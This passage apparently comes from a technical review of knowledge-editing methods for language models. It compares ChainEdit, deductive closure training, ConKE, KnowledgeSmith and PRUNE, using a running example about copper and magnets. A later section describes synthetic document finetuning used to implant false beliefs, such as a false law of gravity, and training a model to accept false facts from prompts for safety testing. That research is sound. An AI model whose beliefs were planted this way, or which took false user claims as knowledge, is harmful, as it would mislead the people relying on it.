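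Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, derive further edits from logical rules. Suppose the new fact is that Alice's father is Carol. The program works as follows:

1. It finds a rule that applies, here that a person's mother is the spouse of their father.
2. It asks the model who Carol's spouse is, and the model answers "Mary".
3. It writes both facts into the model together, that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary.

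The rules come from Wikidata. For each type of relation, the researchers sampled 10,000 pairs of entities and looked for other paths of up to three steps that often connect the same pairs. This gave 3,120 candidate rules. A language model then rated how generally each one holds, and a person chose the final set.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, with and without the derived edits, on the part of RippleEdits about popular subjects. *Logical generalisation* is how often the model correctly answers questions about facts that follow from the edit.

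| Editor | Edited fact right | Logical generalisation | Other facts about the subject right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% → 90.0% | 18.6% → 58.7% | 38.0% → 41.9% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8% → 98.2% | 19.3% → 61.5% | 40.1% → 39.6% |
| LoRA | 100% → 99.9% | 23.7% → 65.7% | 45.6% → 48.2% |

The gains in the third column are large, and only MEMIT's came with a large drawback. MEMIT performs poorly when it makes several edits to the same subject at once, a fault that MEMIT-Merge corrects. The fault would matter more to a user who adds several facts about copper than to one who adds one fact each about copper, aluminium and gold.

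Without derived edits, scores were low mainly because the model usually failed to combine the new fact with facts it already had, not because it lacked those facts. Dong and colleagues also made a version of the test that kept only questions whose connecting facts were already in the model. MEMIT-Merge alone still scored 19.5%, against 71.0% with the derived edits.

The method can also create over-general beliefs, because it accepts rules that the model rates as only "Usually True". One such rule is that a place is on the same continent as its country. French Guiana is part of France but in South America, so an edit about which country a place belongs to could put the place on the wrong continent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't handle rules that hold only under certain conditions.

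For copper, a useful rule would be that if magnets cannot attract a material, they cannot attract objects made of it. This rule would produce edits about the pan and the wire, but also a wrong one about copper pans with a steel base, unless someone added that exception. No sound rule derives a fact about aluminium from one about copper, so ChainEdit could extend a correction to copper objects but could not replace the list.

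### Letting the model write its own training examples

The model itself can work out what follows from a correction. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to write statements that follow from a new fact, discard any inconsistent with it, and fine-tune the model on the rest. (The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from them.) In a second version, they first ask the model for related facts. Given that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister, for example, the model can recall who his wife is and derive a new statement about the prime minister's wife.

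The test used Llama 2 7B and questions that require combining a new fact with others. The table shows the share of correct answers after different numbers of edits.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts alone | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| New facts in a searchable memory | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Direct implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
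| Implications that use related facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Both kinds of implication | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Training on implications helped a great deal with ten edits, but its lead over the memory shrank to four points with 1,000 edits. The scores for ten edits are imprecise because they are based on only 30 test questions, three per edit.

Training on generated facts could strengthen an over-general belief instead of correcting it. A model that still believes metals are magnetic might write, as a related fact, that a magnet attracts aluminium but not copper. The check would not remove this false statement, because it is consistent with the correction. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check the generated statements, or a stronger model should write them.

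Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested property inheritance more directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones, so that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not rely on facts from its earlier training. For example, the model might learn that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals) and that abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), then have to infer that gruds are rony. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on 2,200 short documents about the hierarchy or put a sample of the documents in its prompt.

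The model drew such inferences better from documents in the prompt than from fine-tuning. The researchers then had a model read the documents and write rewordings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the training data. With this addition, the fine-tuned model improved and in many cases did better than the model with the documents in its prompt. To train in a correction about copper, it may therefore help to have a model reason about the correction first and to train on the results.

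Questions about a category stayed hard for every method when the training documents gave only its parent category, so the model had to infer all its other properties. A new alloy that the documents describe only as a type of copper would pose the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether properties carry over from a category to its members, but not whether a model can learn that one member is an exception.

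### Generalising the correction

*ConKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends a correction in a different direction, first to a more general concept and then to new examples of it. The researchers asked models to complete common-sense statements, used another program, VERA, to rate each result's plausibility from 0 to 1, and treated those that scored below 0.5 as errors. For each statement to be edited, GPT-4o wrote a more abstract version and then new examples of that version. The researchers edited the resulting statements, about 160,000 in all, into four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters using MEMIT, ROME and GRACE. GRACE stores its corrections outside the original weights.

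The edited models wrote more plausible statements about new situations, and the best one improved on all five sets of common-sense questions. MEMIT edits did better when they included the abstract versions and new examples.

These results are less informative than they look. VERA both chose the errors and scored the main results, so the models may partly have learned to match VERA's judgments. Two experts confirmed the general trend on a sample of 200 statements, but they judged only statements that had already passed VERA's check. The comparison with MEMIT also doesn't separate the benefit of abstraction from the benefit of more training material.

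Generalising an exception to a broader concept is risky. "A magnet cannot attract a copper coin" could become "a magnet cannot attract a coin", and applying that to specific coins could then produce a false claim about a modern British penny. If it became "a magnet cannot attract a metal object", the correction would replace one over-general belief with its opposite. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the model still accepted true statements about neighbouring cases.

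### Repeating the correction in more forms

A user who has only one fact can still supply it in many wordings. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, varied the number of training examples about a single fact from 1 to 10,000. They tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, mainly using AlphaEdit, on facts from biology, economics, history and physics. One edit changed the date of the discovery of DNA's double helix from 1953 to 1955. The questions had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

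Adding training examples sometimes helped and sometimes did serious damage. The table shows three contrasting cases, in which the training examples were all broad questions about the fact.

| Model and subject | 1 example | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, biology | 20.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, biology | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
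| Llama 3.2 1B, economics | 41.7% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 0% |

The largest model made its whole gain with ten examples, and its score on other subjects stayed at about 81%. In the smallest model, the edit collapsed between 10 and 100 examples, and the score on other subjects fell from 44% to 26%, close to guessing. The scores are all multiples of 1/24, so each probably rests on only 24 questions. The published scores of the two smaller models are identical for 1,000 and 10,000 examples, so the largest sets add no evidence.

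A separate test with MEND showed a more regular pattern. Accuracy on broad questions about biology rose slowly from 35.2% with one example to 38.9% with 1,000, then fell to 20.3% with 10,000. Repeating a correction a few times may therefore help, but there is little reason to repeat it thousands of times.

The paper also compares edits at the "root", "intermediate" and "leaf" levels of a hierarchy. These levels are types of question about one fact, from what the double helix is (root) to how it influenced forensic science (leaf). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a user should correct a belief about a category, such as "metals are magnetic", or about a subtype, such as "copper is magnetic".

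Luo and colleagues conclude that edits tend to spread too far, but their main measure doesn't show this. It counts wrong answers to questions that require reasoning from the edited fact. Those answers are supposed to change, so a wrong answer may mean that the edit did not spread far enough. Luo and colleagues also contradict themselves about where the problem is worst, naming the higher levels in one place and the lower levels in another.

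### Thousands of documents about one fact

*Synthetic document finetuning*, which Slocum and colleagues used to implant the false law of gravity described earlier, supplies far more than a list of consequences. A language model first writes several paragraphs describing a world in which the new claim is true. It then generates articles, textbook passages and other documents from that description. The model to be changed trains on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

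A single fact often doesn't determine what else should change, but the long description can supply that information. A description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, can say whether a year is still as long. A description about copper could likewise state that aluminium and gold aren't magnetic either, that iron is, and that scrapyards use magnets to separate iron from the other metals.

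The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They compared the documents with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which received each clause of the description as a separate edit. The prompted model used the claims in related tasks but often dropped them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Writing a long list of facts about metals into a model one sentence at a time may have the same problem.

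Beliefs learned from the documents were much firmer, and usually survived four turns of argument with another model. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference to them. The exceptions were beliefs that contradict basic science or history, which often gave way under scrutiny. The variety of the documents mattered, since training on rewordings of the description worked less well.

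Those tests used false claims, whereas "a magnet cannot attract copper" is true. A true correction should fit better with the rest of a model's training data, so it might need fewer documents, but the experiment did not measure this.

Generating thousands of documents for every correction is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to generate documents only once. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a one-sentence statement of the fact before each document. They then put a new fact in the same place in the prompt, without generating any documents about it, and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

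| Facts used in training | Rate of acting on a new fact without citing the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

So one sentence can be enough if the model has been trained on many other facts, as PropMEND's editor also was on familiar kinds of question. But the 9% understates how well the original model did. It often followed the new fact while mentioning that the fact came from the prompt, and the researchers counted this as a failure. A user who corrects a model about copper would be happy with "as you said, a magnet can't attract copper".

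The model trained on many facts was also easier to talk out of a new fact than a model trained only on documents about that fact. But it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the single-fact models became worse at this. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would believe false statements, for use in safety tests. In a consumer product, the same training would make a model accept a user's false claim that all pennies are copper.

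### Does a model learn the word "not"?

Most corrections of an over-general belief are negative statements, and a weight edit can fail to capture the word "not", as happened in the edits with "is not English". Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because "a magnet cannot attract copper" differs from the false claim only in the word "cannot".

One way around the problem is to train the model on questions that ask it to verify the false statement, with "False" as the answer, as Akyürek and colleagues did for fact-checking. They tested Llama 2 7B on 250 pairs of similar statements, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The last column of the table is not in the paper but is calculated from its other figures.

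| Training | Both statements judged correctly | Both called true | Both called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only examples in the prompt | 36.8% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| Generated contradictions | 47.6% | 12.0% | 36.8% |
| Generated implications and contradictions | 49.6% | 19.2% | 27.6% |

After training on contradictions, the model judged more pairs correctly, so it had learned something about which statements are false. But it also called both statements in a pair false twice as often, so it had partly just learned to say "false" more. Adding implications reduced this tendency. A model trained on a list of metals that magnets cannot attract might similarly start saying "no" about iron, so it may help to mix true statements about iron and nickel with the exceptions.

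The replacement rule has an advantage here because most of it is positive. A model that ignored the negative part would still learn that magnets attract iron, nickel and cobalt. But it would have no reason to stop believing that they attract copper, so it still needs to learn the negative part.

### When the edits add up

Adding exceptions for 80 metals to a model, plus five consequences of each exception, would take 480 edits. If a program makes them one after another, each one after the first changes a model that earlier edits have already altered.

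Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, found that a series of edits damages a model faster when the edits are about concepts. They used ROME to edit Llama 2 7B. The model's general abilities stayed fairly stable up to about 50 edits to ordinary facts and declined noticeably after 100, but they were already collapsing at 50 when the edits replaced the definition of a category. The table shows the results for the concept edits. Its last column is the score on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 50%.

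| Concept edits | New definitions recalled | Change in which examples belong | General language task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2% | 25% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 10% | 0% |
| 200 | 10.1% | −9% | 0% |

After 200 edits, the model had forgotten most of the new definitions and become slightly more likely to place examples in their old categories. The researchers conclude that concepts are harder to edit than facts because they are more abstract. Edit length could also explain some of the difference, because a definition is a phrase or sentence, while a new fact is often just a name.

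They trace the damage to the *condition number* of the edited matrix, written

κ = σₘₐₓ / σₘᵢₙ

where σₘₐₓ and σₘᵢₙ are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values, roughly the most and the least that it can stretch a vector. When κ is large, a further edit can disturb the stored facts more. In their measurements, σₘᵢₙ hardly changed as edits accumulated, while σₘₐₓ kept growing. The largest singular value of ROME's combined changes rose from 7.3 after 10 edits to 57.6 after 200. For MEMIT, it rose from 7.5 to 935.

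One reason for the growth is that similar edits add up because they go in the same direction. If a program makes exactly the same change 100 times, the total change is 100 times as large as a single one. A list of exceptions could have this problem, since every edit has the same answer ("no") and the keys for different metals are probably similar.

Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks the largest parts of the combined change. It leaves a singular value σ̂ of the combined change alone unless it exceeds m, the largest singular value of the original matrix. In that case it replaces σ̂ with

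m + log_α(σ̂ / m)

where α controls how strongly the value shrinks. After 200 concept edits, the model with PRUNE recalled 35.8% of the new definitions and scored 46.2% on the language task. This is far better than 10.1% and 0%, but the model had still lost most of its edits. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the damage from each edit, so a high condition number doesn't prove that a particular fact has changed.

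More recent editors lose less accuracy as edits accumulate. In the five-edit test by Luo and colleagues, accuracy on the first edited fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% after four more edits. In the 2026 comparisons described earlier, some newer editors also worked over much longer series of edits, but those tests mostly used unrelated facts, so they don't show what happens when hundreds of edits all concern one category.

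Making the edits together avoids some of the trouble. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of original facts edited at once from 2 to 100 on Qwen2.5 1.5B, MEMIT-Merge's success on the edited facts fell from 97.6% to 91.5%, and logical generalisation fell from 61.0% to 52.1%. This decline is much gentler than ROME's, although the models and tests differ. For a belief like "metals are magnetic", it is probably better still to make fewer edits by adding the replacement rule with a few examples of both kinds, such as copper and aluminium, which are not magnetic, and iron and nickel, which are.
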